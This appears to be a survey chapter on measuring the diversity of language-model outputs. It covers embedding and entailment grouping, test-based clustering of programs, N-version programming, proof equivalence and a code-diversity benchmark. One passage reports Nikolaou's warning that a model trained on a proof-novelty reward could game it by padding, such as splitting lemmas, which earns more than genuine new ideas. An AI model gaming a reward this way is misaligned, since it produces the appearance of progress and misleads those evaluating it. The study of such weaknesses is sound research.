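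The figure of 200 is only as reliable as the threshold, which Si and colleagues chose by looking at examples. Among the pairs they print, "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" have a cosine of 0.81 and count as duplicates. This seems right, since both break a question into smaller and smaller parts, have the model state its confidence in each, and combine the results. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" have a cosine of 0.77 and count as two ideas. The first has the model answer as several imaginary experts, each with a confidence score. The second has it weight several interpretations and then narrow them down with further prompts. A reader could reasonably call these one idea with two procedures. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would merge them, along with an unknown number of other pairs.

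The method may also err the other way, by counting distinct proposals as duplicates. All the proposals on a topic share their subject and their template, and both probably raise the cosine similarity between any two of them. It is hard to doubt that the model repeated itself heavily, but the exact figure of 5 per cent depends on the choice of embedding model and cut-off.

### Claims from 27 models and from the web

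Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used entailment on a far larger scale to measure the variety of claims about the world that people meet when they use language models as a source of knowledge. Of their 155 topics, 30 were general, such as democracy or free speech, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. Each of 27 models answered 200 differently worded prompts on every topic, once with excerpts from web pages to draw on and once without. Another model then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims.

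The researchers combined the two tests to sort the claims into classes. For each new claim, they used embeddings to find the six most similar earlier claims, then used two-way entailment to check whether any of them had the same meaning. They then calculated the *Hill–Shannon diversity* of the classes, which is e raised to the power of the entropy and can be read as an effective number of classes. It is 4 if four claims are equally common, and about 1.4 for the uneven 0.9 and 0.1 split in the Paris example.

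For comparison, they ran the top 40 Google results on each topic through the same steps. The web pages had an average diversity of 3,110, which was 18.7 per cent higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model in the study. Diversity had risen over time in every model family except Qwen. Giving models excerpts from web pages also raised it, from about 940 to about 1,600 on average. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

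Wright and colleagues regard the gap between search and GPT-5 as a minimum, because their sample covered a smaller share of what is on the web than of what the models can produce. But missed matches between claims may have inflated the count for search more than for the models. When they used a model to check the groups, it classified 13.8 per cent of the ungrouped claims as belonging in an existing group, and web pages come from many writers, who probably word the same fact in more ways than a single model does. The diversity score also doesn't depend on whether claims are true, so an invented fact raises it as much as a real one.

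The choice of relation made a large difference to the findings. With the embedding model that Si and colleagues used, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a cosine of 0.94. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" gives 0.805. Both pairs would count as duplicates at a threshold of 0.8, though a threshold that works for whole proposals may not suit single sentences. When Wright and colleagues grouped their claims by embeddings alone, missed matches fell to 0.4 per cent, but the groups' coherence also fell, from 4.17 to 3.48 on a five-point scale. When they used a common shortcut, the average cosine between whole responses, the general rise over time disappeared, as did the effects of model size and of web excerpts.

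### Different meanings, one option

Even a perfect test of meaning would let some padding through. "Take the 9:40 train" and "Take the 10:10 train" differ in meaning, and a timetable would supply dozens more such answers, but someone deciding whether to drive or take the train would count them all as one option.

In other cases, comparing meanings groups together answers that should count as different. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times each to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Every proof was Euclid's, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. When the possible answers are unlimited, Kirsten and colleagues suggest grouping them by type, such as proof strategy. Comparing meaning alone doesn't produce these groups. All the known proofs would count as the same answer if we compared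 what they establish, because they establish the same theorem. Comparing them sentence by sentence could instead separate two write-ups of Euclid's proof because one includes an extra remark.

Park and Cho address the same question with an example from astronomy. A model asked how to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, may describe using the brightness of certain stars or the delays in light that reaches Earth by different paths. Park and Cho count these answers as two meanings only to the extent that they are two methods of measurement.

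The problem is worse with computer programs. "Returns the largest number in a list" is a fair description of all five functions in the earlier example, so a checker that compared descriptions would count them as one. The description leaves out how each function works and what it does with an empty list. Entailment models don't help much with the code itself, since they learn from pairs of ordinary sentences. The surest way to find the difference between A and E is to run both on an empty list.

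## What if the answers must behave differently?

Behavioural equivalence, as noted earlier, means giving the same output on every relevant input. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, write this as

$$\phi_1 \equiv \phi_2 \iff f_{\phi_1}(x) = f_{\phi_2}(x) \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

where $f_\phi$ is the function that the program φ computes and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs. Besides the valid inputs, somebody has to specify what counts as output. In the examples below, an error counts as an output and running time doesn't, so a slow program and a fast one can be equivalent.

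No program can decide this relation for every pair of programs. For any program P, we can write a function that runs P, ignores the result, and then does the same as function A from the earlier example. This new function is equivalent to A exactly when P eventually stops. A program that could always decide equivalence could therefore always decide whether a program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. When the domain is finite and all the programs stop, trying every input would give the answer, but there may be too many inputs to try. For example, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit whole numbers.

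### Grouping programs by their test outputs

The usual substitute is to run the programs on a limited set of test inputs. A program's outputs, in order, form its *output vector*, and programs with identical vectors go in the same group.

The table compares A and E with a new function, F, which is the same as A except that it starts with `best = 0` instead of the first number in the list. The last column shows the groups after each additional input.

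| Input | A | E | F | Classes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | 3 | 3 | AEF |
| [7] | 7 | 7 | 7 | AEF |
| [-4, -1] | -1 | -1 | 0 | AE / F |
| [] | error | None | 0 | A / E / F |

After two inputs, the programs form one class. The third input separates F from the others, because F is wrong whenever all the numbers are negative, and the fourth separates A from E.

Adding a test input can split a class of answers but never merge two classes. The distinct count from testing is therefore a minimum, as long as every input is valid. One valid input is enough to prove that two answers differ, but answers that match on every test may still differ on an untested input. Invalid inputs can make the count too high. If the request rules out empty lists, for example, the difference between A and E in the last row shouldn't count. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis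 of Test-Driven Code Generation*, tie their tests to the task description partly to avoid splitting answers over cases the task leaves undefined.

How many tests are enough? If two programs differ on a share δ of the inputs, the probability that m randomly drawn tests all miss the difference is

$$(1 - \delta)^m$$

The chance of missing a difference that affects one input in a hundred is 37 per cent with 100 random tests and 0.7 per cent with 500. Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that hundreds of random tests suffice in practice, because most real defects affect a sizeable share of inputs. F is an exception. If every list has ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive, A and F differ on one list in 1,024, and 100 random tests miss the difference 91 per cent of the time. A tester who deliberately includes a list of negative numbers finds it at once.

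### When the specification fixes every output

Ravuri and Amarasinghe assume that every task has a single correct output for each input, as do Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*. Under this assumption, all correct programs form one class, as the five functions did on non-empty lists, so any list of programs with a distinct count of five contains at least four wrong ones.

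Ravuri and Amarasinghe use this to catch errors. They sample 100 programs for a task, group them by output vector, and return a program from the largest group only if that group's share exceeds a threshold. They reason that correct programs behave alike, whereas programs with random mistakes behave differently from one another. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, about 65 per cent of the models' programs were wrong. With one threshold, the method answered 36.8 per cent of the problems and kept errors to 2 per cent. With a stricter one, it answered 15.6 per cent and made no errors. They chose the thresholds on the same problems, so the error rates could be higher on new ones. The figures leave out seven of the 219 problems because they accept more than one output.

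A request for different behaviour can succeed on problems of that kind. Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the longest word in a sentence and doesn't mention ties. Given "the cat sat", a program that returns the first of the longest words gives "the", one that returns the last gives "sat", and one that returns the first in alphabetical order gives "cat". All three meet the specification. They agree on every sentence with a single longest word, so a test set without ties puts them in one class, and adding "the cat sat" to the tests puts them in three.

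The input that splits the class also shows the person asking which decision the specification left out, but only if the programs disagree. In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, four tasks had a wrong answer above the threshold, and in every case the model had misunderstood the prompt. Most of its programs shared the misreading, so their agreement looked like confidence. When the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each prompt, the model produced correct solutions with high confidence.

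### Ten submissions from a million programs

Asking for different behaviour can be worthwhile even when only one behaviour is correct, if nobody yet knows which one. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early example, in which DeepMind's system generated up to a million programs for each programming contest problem but could submit only ten.

The researchers first discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement. This removed about 99 per cent, but often left thousands. Many of these had different code but behaved alike, so choosing at random would have wasted submissions on repeats. The researchers trained a second model to write new test inputs, ran the remaining programs on them, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. They then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. Some of the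 new inputs broke the rules of the problem, but even those could help tell programs apart.

With 100,000 samples per problem, grouping raised the share of problems that the largest model solved from 28.2 to 31.8 per cent on the validation set and from 27.7 to 29.6 per cent on the test set. With a smaller model, grouping made no clear difference at 1,000 samples (12.4 per cent without it and 12.2 with it), but raised the share from 24.2 to 28.4 per cent at a million. This is expected, because discarding 99 per cent of 1,000 programs leaves about ten, and AlphaCode could submit ten. AlphaCode ranked around the middle of the field in ten contests. Those results are long out of date, but grouping by behaviour is still in use, and Menet and colleagues analyse several later selection methods that use it or a graded version of it.

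The AlphaCode researchers also measured how often weak tests put wrong programs in the same class as correct ones. They inspected one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a model had apparently solved. With the tests scraped from the contest site, about 12 per problem, 62 per cent of the accepted programs were wrong. After the researchers added generated tests, which brought the average to 204 per problem, and removed problems that still had too few, the figure was 4 per cent.

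### Entailment tests on code

Semantic entropy, described in the previous section, groups answers by two-way entailment. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same grouping works on code. The test used 1,055 problems in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL, the standard language for database queries. Each of five models answered every problem eleven times.

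The entailment model put all eleven answers in one group for over 80 per cent of the Python and SQL problems. For Java, it occasionally found two or three groups. The researchers then replaced the entailment model with a language model that judged, without running the code, whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. This produced between one and eleven groups for the Python problems. *Functional entropy* is the entropy of these groups.

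Both measures are meant to give wrong programs a higher entropy than correct ones. The table shows how often each did this for a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong program, as a range over the five models. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Language | Groups by entailment | Groups by judged behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53 (one model 0.74) | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
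| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

Entailment did little better than guessing because entropy is zero when all the programs fall into one group, whether they are right or wrong. The two columns use the same kind of summary score, so the gap between them is due to the choice of relation.

Bouchard and colleagues ran some of the code to check the judge. In over 93 per cent of the judge's groups with more than one member, the programs gave matching results. The judge more often made the mistake of separating programs that behaved the same. It separated 10 to 18 per cent of the Python programs from others with identical test outputs, although some of those may differ on inputs that the tests missed. The researchers regard this as the safer mistake for detecting errors, since it only makes the system look less certain than it is. It is the more harmful mistake when checking a request for different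 programs, because every wrongly split group inflates the count of distinct programs. The researchers recommend running the code whenever good tests and a suitable environment exist, and see functional entropy as a substitute for cases such as queries to a private database.

### Backups that should not fail together

Programs that serve as backups for each other should be compared by their behaviour. In *N-version programming*, an idea from the late 1970s, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The system runs the versions side by side and uses the output that most of them give.

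If each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs, and their failures are independent, then the share on which at least two fail is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three versions each fail on one in a thousand inputs, and their failures are independent, the majority fails on about three in a million. If all three fail on the same inputs, the majority still fails on one in a thousand, so the extra versions don't help.

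An engineer who builds such a system cares about whether two versions fail on the same input, not simply about how many distinct versions there are. Three perfect versions would count as one because they all behave the same, but they would never fail. Sharing a failure isn't an equivalence relation, because it isn't transitive. If P fails on inputs 1 and 2, Q on 2 and 3, and R on 3 and 4, then P shares a failure with Q, and Q with R, but P and R share none. Researchers therefore measure how much the failures overlap instead of sorting the versions into classes.

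*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on 15 conditions on a set of radar points. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs, and far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Later work by the same team traced most of the coincidences to a few kinds of mistake, chiefly in the geometry.

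In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the entry test of 200 random inputs. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. Ron and colleagues calculated from the individual failure rates that two or more versions would fail together on about 115 inputs if the failures were independent, but this happened on 429 inputs.

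Most of the trouble came from two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through the three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the output of agents from several companies. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

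The entry test was unlikely to catch it. Most of the faulty versions probably failed on about 419 inputs in a million, as the calculation below suggests. By the formula for missed differences, such a version has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests. Even the worst version had a 12 per cent chance of passing.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups. But the worst version accounts for more than half of the single-version failures, and the other 47 average about 173. The group average is almost exactly what it would be if 18 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 of the groups would contain at least two of the 18, and the average would be 5,406 × 419 / 17,296, or 131. Voting therefore seems to have removed nearly all the isolated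 mistakes but not the shared one.

### Do different models help?

A single specification may be unusual, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 contest problems. The researchers gave these to twelve models, in five programming languages and with three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the structure and failures of the rest.

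CodeBLEU scores structural similarity by combining shared word sequences with the similarity of the programs' syntax trees and data flow. Two C++ programs scored 0.76 on average when they came from the same model and 0.55 when they came from different models. Changing the kind of prompt shifted the score by only 0.02 to 0.03.

Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of failures each pair of programs shared with the number expected by chance. If one program fails $F_i$ of T tests and another fails $F_j$, they should share about $F_i F_j / T$ failures if they fail independently. Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should therefore share about one failure. On ordinary inputs, 65.9 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and on edge cases 71.8 per cent did. Part of this excess may not reflect shared mistakes, because the formula treats all tests as equally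 hard, and many programs fail a hard test for unrelated reasons. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately to reduce this problem, but tests also vary in difficulty within each group.

Single programs solved a problem completely 88 per cent of the time on average, and majority votes among five did so 91 per cent of the time. This gain was 44 per cent of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was 24 per cent. Using different models helped most, using different languages helped less, and using different prompts, including the one used to request unconventional solutions, hardly mattered. No combination beat the best single model. The study didn't include the largest models of its time, so the exact percentages may not hold for stronger models.

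Wei and colleagues found a larger benefit from mixing models. They generated six programs for each of a set of easy problems and looked at the problems where at least three programs were wrong. With one small model, five or six programs behaved in the same wrong way on 31 per cent of these problems, and with another model they did so on 49 per cent. When three programs came from each model, the figure fell to 6 per cent. This benefit isn't guaranteed. As the circle mistake in Ron and colleagues' experiment shows, a tempting shortcut can mislead models from several companies at once.

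Programs can also fail on different inputs for the same reason. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, which asks whether certain values in a grid are connected, 34 partly correct programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns. Sorting these programs by which tests they fail would put them in 16 classes, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

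## What if the answers must use a different method?

Structural equivalence groups answers by how they work. It would put most of the faulty grid programs in one class, because they share one mistaken idea, and it would put answers that scan a list in a different class from answers that sort it. It is hard to decide how much two answers can differ in detail before they count as different methods. Mathematicians asked the same question about proofs long before there were language models.

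In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert drew up a list of open problems, of which he published 23. He left out a 24th, which the historian Rüdiger Thiele found in Hilbert's notebooks about a century later. The 24th problem was to find criteria for the simplicity of proofs. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) points out that the same note also contains a different problem, which amounts to deciding when two proofs are essentially the same. Hilbert wanted mathematicians who had two proofs of a theorem to keep going until they had derived each from the other, or until it was clear which different conditions and aids the proofs used.

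*Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* describes two trivial ways to decide whether two proofs are the same. One counts them as the same whenever they prove the same formula, which leaves every theorem with only one proof. The other requires their syntax to match, so any rewriting makes a new proof. In 1971 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed a rule between these extremes, in which we remove the detours from both proofs and compare what remains, their *normal forms*. (Proving a general lemma and then using it only once is a detour.) However, proofs in formal logic correspond to programs, and the paper objects that Prawitz's rule, translated to programs, makes any two the same if they have the same input–output behaviour. A fast program and a very slow one could then count as the same.

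### Is there a correct relation for algorithms?

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that captures when two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm rather than just compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such relation exists.

One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, 12 and 6, and 6 and 6. Most mathematicians would call either version the Euclidean algorithm.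 But subtraction takes more steps, and a child who hasn't learned to divide can still do it. Whether the two versions differ also depends on the programming language. On a machine that stores numbers as rows of tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions may become the same program.

People may disagree about such cases, but Blass and colleagues consider differences in purpose more important. Suppose one program's output is another program's input. A programmer can store the whole intermediate result, which is faster but uses more memory, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it. These are different algorithms if memory is tight, but the difference may be an implementation detail if neither time nor memory is scarce.

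Even one person with one purpose may not have an equivalence relation in mind, because small differences can add up. Quicksort picks an item, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and then does the same to each part. Programmers often stop splitting when a part has M items or fewer and finish with insertion sort, which moves each item to its place among the items before it. Changing M from 10 to 11 hardly makes a new algorithm. But on a list of 1,000 items, M = 1 gives quicksort and M = 1,000 gives pure insertion sort. If each value of M counts as the same algorithm as the next, then quicksort and insertion sort must also count as the same algorithm, because equivalence relations are transitive.

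A grader can still draw a line, say at M = 100, and get proper classes. But the line is arbitrary, and programs just on either side of it will be almost identical.

Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. Two programs that compute the same function are linked by chains of rewriting rules, where each rule must preserve what every program computes. A chain's score is the length of the shortest description of its most complicated rule, and the distance between two programs is the lowest score of any chain linking them. Repeating a rule doesn't raise the score, so small steps don't add up. For example, the rule "raise M by one" gives the same score for going from M = 1 to M = 1,000 as for going from 1 to 2. Up to a constant, any cut-off on the distance gives an equivalence relation. But Doubrovinski also proves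 that, for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no program can estimate these distances even roughly, so a checker can't use them.

### Five proofs about prime numbers

In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) compares practical measures of how much proofs differ, using five proofs that there are infinitely many primes.

- **Euclid.** Suppose a finite list contains every prime. Multiply the primes on it together and add 1. The smallest prime factor of the result must be on the list, so it divides the product. It also divides the product plus 1, which is impossible, because no prime divides two consecutive numbers.
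- **Euclid with a lemma.** This version first proves, by the same construction, that every finite list misses some prime, and then derives the theorem from that lemma.
- **Euclid in finer steps.** This is the original proof with one step spelled out. To show that a prime on the list divides the product, it writes the product as that prime times all the others.
- **Goldbach.** The numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, of the form $2^{2^i} + 1$, have no common factors. If the list has k primes, take the first k + 1 of these numbers. Their smallest prime factors must all be on the list, so two of them must be equal, which is a contradiction.
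- **Furstenberg.** This proof uses topology, the study of "open" and "closed" sets. It builds its open sets from arithmetic progressions, such as …, −4, 1, 6, 11, …, so every non-empty open set is infinite. If there were finitely many primes, the set containing only 1 and −1 would be open, which is a contradiction.

Nikolaou regards the three versions of Euclid's proof as the same, Goldbach's as similar and Furstenberg's as very different. By that judgement, the five proofs count as three distinct ones.

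Nikolaou wrote all five proofs in a formal language that a program can check. Comparing the formal texts directly does not reproduce the intuitive grouping, because moving a few steps into a lemma changes the text about as much as finding a new argument does. On a scale where 1 means identical, Euclid's proof has a similarity of 0.51 to the version with a lemma, 0.50 to Goldbach's proof and 0.51 to Furstenberg's.

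### From five classes to one

Nikolaou also arranges five relations from finest to coarsest.

| Two proofs are the same if they … | Classes | Distinct count |
|---|---|---|
| have the same formal text, apart from variable names | Euclid / lemma / finer steps / Goldbach / Furstenberg | 5 |
| have the same normal form | Euclid, lemma / finer steps / Goldbach / Furstenberg | 4 |
| connect the theorem to the same places in the same lemmas | Euclid, lemma / finer steps / Goldbach / Furstenberg | 4 |
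| find the same missing prime for every list tested | Euclid, lemma, finer steps, Furstenberg / Goldbach | 2 |
| prove the same theorem | all five | 1 |

These counts follow from the paper's pairwise distances. The distance between two proofs is how coarse the relation must be before they count as the same. It is 0.25 between Euclid's proof and the version with a lemma, 1 between Goldbach's proof and every other proof, and 0.75 for the remaining pairs. Nikolaou's separate measures of connections and of missing primes give the same classes.

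Reducing the proofs to normal form handles the lemma as Prawitz intended. Euclid's original and the version with a lemma each take seven simplifying steps, after which their formal texts are the same apart from variable names. The version in finer steps still has a different text, because it uses different library lemmas, which simplification does not change.

None of the five relations gives the intuitive count of three. To get three, a relation would have to group the finer version with Euclid's original and keep Furstenberg's proof separate, but on this scale both join Euclid's at the same point. The order of the relations is also partly a choice. Nikolaou notes that having the same connections and finding the same primes are not comparable in general, so either could come first.

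### Euclid's prime in Furstenberg's proof

Furstenberg's proof, which uses topology, ends up in the same class as Euclid's because the two return the same primes when run as programs. A proof that no finite list contains every prime can also work as a program that takes a list of primes and returns one that is missing. Nikolaou ran each proof on all 1,024 subsets of the first ten primes. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, Euclid's proof calculates 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211, which is prime, and returns it. Goldbach's proof tries 3, 5 and 17, and returns 17, the first that isn't on the list. Furstenberg's proof also returns 211, and it agrees with Euclid's on all 1,024 lists, while Goldbach's agrees with Euclid's on only 16 per cent.

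Furstenberg's proof leads to Euclid's number because of how its open sets work. If there are no primes outside the list, the numbers that no listed prime divides form an open set containing 1. That set must then contain an arithmetic progression through 1, and its step can be the product of the listed primes. For the list above, the progression is 1, 211, 421 and so on. The proof needs a number larger than 1 from the progression, and the first is the product plus 1, which is Euclid's number. The mathematician I. D. Mercer had already shown by hand in 2009 that Furstenberg's argument is Euclid's in a different form.

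The two proofs still use very different concepts. Euclid's relies on 13 items, directly or through other lemmas, and Furstenberg's relies on 23. They share nine of their 27 distinct items, a similarity of 0.33. Goldbach's proof and Euclid's share nine of 21, a similarity of 0.43. Goldbach's is therefore closer to Euclid's in the ideas it uses, although Furstenberg's is closer in the result it computes.

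The agreement also depends on a detail that Furstenberg's proof doesn't specify. The proof uses a lemma that a non-empty open set contains arbitrarily large numbers, but any of those numbers could be taken. Nikolaou's program takes the first one after 1 in the progression. If it takes the second instead, which is twice the product plus 1, the proof gives a different prime from Euclid's on all 1,024 lists. For the list 2, 3, the missing prime is then 13 instead of 7.

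With that change, the relation based on missing primes would give the three intuitive classes instead of two. But this would be luck, since the change doesn't affect the argument a mathematician reads in Furstenberg's proof. Nikolaou considers the first number the natural choice, but concludes that when a proof uses a lemma that doesn't construct its result, what the proof computes is only as definite as the program chosen for the lemma.

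### Nineteen proofs in Lean

Because five proofs written for a small, purpose-built checker are a narrow test, Nikolaou repeated the study in Lean, a widely used program for checking proofs, with its mathematical library, Mathlib. This study covers 19 proofs of three theorems: the infinity of primes, the irrationality of the square root of 2, and the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers.

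Lean's own rule for when proofs are the same is the coarsest possible. It treats any two proofs of one statement as equal, so the number of distinct proofs is always one. Comparing normal forms was too fine. For all three theorems, the basic proof and its rewritten version had different normal forms, even though the rewriting only moved steps into lemmas or changed how the proof stated an induction. Lean users write proofs with commands that fill in many steps automatically, and small changes in the commands can produce very different formal texts.

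The measures that best matched Nikolaou's own grouping compare what the proofs depend on. Averaged over the three theorems, the share of common dependencies is 1.00 for the rewritten proofs, 0.66 for the similar ones and 0.45 for the dissimilar ones. But the individual results for the prime theorem show a problem that can't be seen in these averages.

| Proof | Intuitive relation to Euclid | Share of common dependencies |
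|---|---|---|
| Euclid with a lemma | same | 1.00 |
| Goldbach | similar | 0.88 |
| Euclid in finer steps | same | 0.71 |
| Furstenberg | dissimilar | 0.70 |
| Citation of Mathlib's own proof | similar | 0.66 |
| Euler and Erdős | dissimilar | 0.33 |

No cut-off on this measure sorts the proofs into the intuitive classes. Any cut-off low enough to group the finer version with Euclid's original also includes Goldbach's proof. Mathlib's own proof uses Euclid's idea with a slightly different number, but the proof that cites it is further from Euclid's than Furstenberg's is. A short proof that cites a library result looks unlike a longer one that spells out the same argument.

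A proof's citations can also hide a dependence on the theorem it proves. The last proof in the table, based on work by Euler and Erdős, adds up the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, one for each prime. The sum grows without limit, so there must be infinitely many primes. Nikolaou traced the proof's dependencies through Mathlib and found that one of the technical lemmas relied on the infinity of primes, which Mathlib proves in Euclid's way. The proof is logically sound, but it can't serve as a safeguard against a mistake in Euclid's argument because it depends on that argument.

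The intuitive relations in the table are Nikolaou's own judgements. A survey for mathematicians is ready, but its ratings are not part of the study, so the results show how well each measure agrees with one person's sense of sameness.

### Padding for proofs

Nikolaou warns that once somebody uses a measure as a goal, for example to reward a model for new proofs, there is an incentive to exploit each weakness in the measure.

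| If the score changes when a proof … | then the measure rewards … |
|---|---|
| renames its variables | renaming |
| takes a detour, such as an extra lemma | detours |
| gives the same argument in more detail | splitting lemmas into smaller ones |
| uses different vocabulary | swapping a lemma for an equivalent one from another field |

Even the best measure in the Lean study has one of these weaknesses. If a reward equaled the fraction of dependencies that two proofs don't share, Goldbach's proof would earn 0.12 when compared with Euclid's, and Euclid's argument written in finer steps would earn 0.29. A model trained on that reward would gain more than twice as much by splitting a lemma as by finding Goldbach's idea.

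The paper's remedy is to count a proof as new only if it is new at several levels at once, which makes padding harder. But someone still has to choose the levels. If the levels include the missing primes, and a proof has to be new at every level, Furstenberg's proof doesn't count as new once Euclid's is on the list. Few mathematicians who asked for five different proofs would accept that.

### The same path in more detail

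The problem with finer steps extends beyond one theorem. It accounts for most of the apparent differences between human and AI proofs in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, citing only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. An AI judge then compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's classic English translation, and sorted the valid proofs into those with the same citations, those that follow the same logical path in more or less detail, and those that take a different path.

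| Model | Same citations | Same path, different detail | Different path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 4.6% | 68.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.0% | 86.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9% | 63.4% | 34.6% |

What counts as different affects the comparison between models as well as the totals. If any change of citations is enough, 94 to 98 per cent of each model's proofs differ from Euclid's, and the three models look almost equally original. If only a new path counts, GPT-6 Astra produced nearly five times as many different proofs as Claude Fable 5.1.

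Much of the extra detail comes from citing things a human writer would leave unsaid. About 40 per cent of the AI citations are to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent in the human proofs. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Two human experts checked every proof the AI judge had marked as wrong and a sample of those it had put on a different path, and made only a few corrections. The distinction between "same path" and "different path" still depends mostly on the AI judge.

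*ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make this boundary easier for people to inspect. It turns each of two written proofs into a map of its claims and the links between them, then proposes which parts correspond. One step in the first proof can match several in the second, so added detail doesn't automatically count as a new argument. For two versions of Euclid's proof, the system matched the main theorems, the supporting lemmas and their proofs. For two proofs of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality by different methods, its only high-confidence matches were a shared definition and the theorem itself. The paper tests only four pairs and leaves a human reviewer to decide whether two proofs take the same approach.

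### Paradigms, techniques and data structures

For programs, the *DivAlgo* benchmark makes the level of detail explicit. The labels Jangra and Muresan use for each solution come from a list of 13 paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures. For one problem, the first solution uses the paradigm "simulation", which means acting out the process in the question step by step, and stores its data in a simple array. The second uses "bitmasking", which packs yes-or-no facts into the binary digits of a number, and stores its data in a two-dimensional table.

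*DivAlgo* reserves 1,000 of its problems, each with a pair of human solutions, for testing models. These pairs divide much like the full set: 428 differ in paradigm, 280 share a paradigm but differ in technique, and 212 differ only in data structure. The number of pairs that count as different is therefore 428, 708 or 920, depending on the level chosen. The other 80 pairs have identical labels, although language models had judged the two solutions to be different earlier in the selection process. Jangra and Muresan found that six models rating the similarity of 100 pairs disagreed mainly about where to draw the line between similar and different.

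The study also compares the variety in whole sets of solutions using the Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of different solutions. The human solutions scored 14.27 on average. The most varied of 24 models scored 4.84, about a third as much, although each model had 50 attempts at every problem and the typical human set had only 25 solutions. The ratio of these scores is 34 per cent, but the paper's abstract gives about 31 per cent, possibly because it averages the ratios for individual problems instead of dividing one average by the other. The paper also mentions a single-model score of 4.32, which would be 30 per cent of the human score.

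This comparison is between one model and many programmers. Pooling the solutions of all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69. Repeatedly asking one model for a solution different from its earlier ones scored higher, at 8.83. For sets of 25 solutions, that model reached 70.5 per cent of the human score on 412 problems where it and the human programmers each had at least 25 correct solutions.

Coding style may explain some of the remaining gap. The score relies on an embedding model that Jangra and Muresan trained to imitate the judgements of larger models. When given one pair that the larger models labelled similar and one they labelled different, it ranks the two correctly only about 73 per cent of the time. If it also responds to coding habits, that would raise the score of a crowd of programmers more than that of one model.

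A second test uses the labels instead of embeddings. It checks whether ten solutions include at least one match for each of the two human solutions in a pair. The figures are for ten solutions from Gemma-4-31B, the best of the three models in this test, and for ten other human solutions to the same problems.

| The pair differs in | Model, independent attempts | Model, asked to avoid repeats | Other human solutions |
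|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 28.2% | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| Technique | 21.8% | 37.9% | 59.0% |
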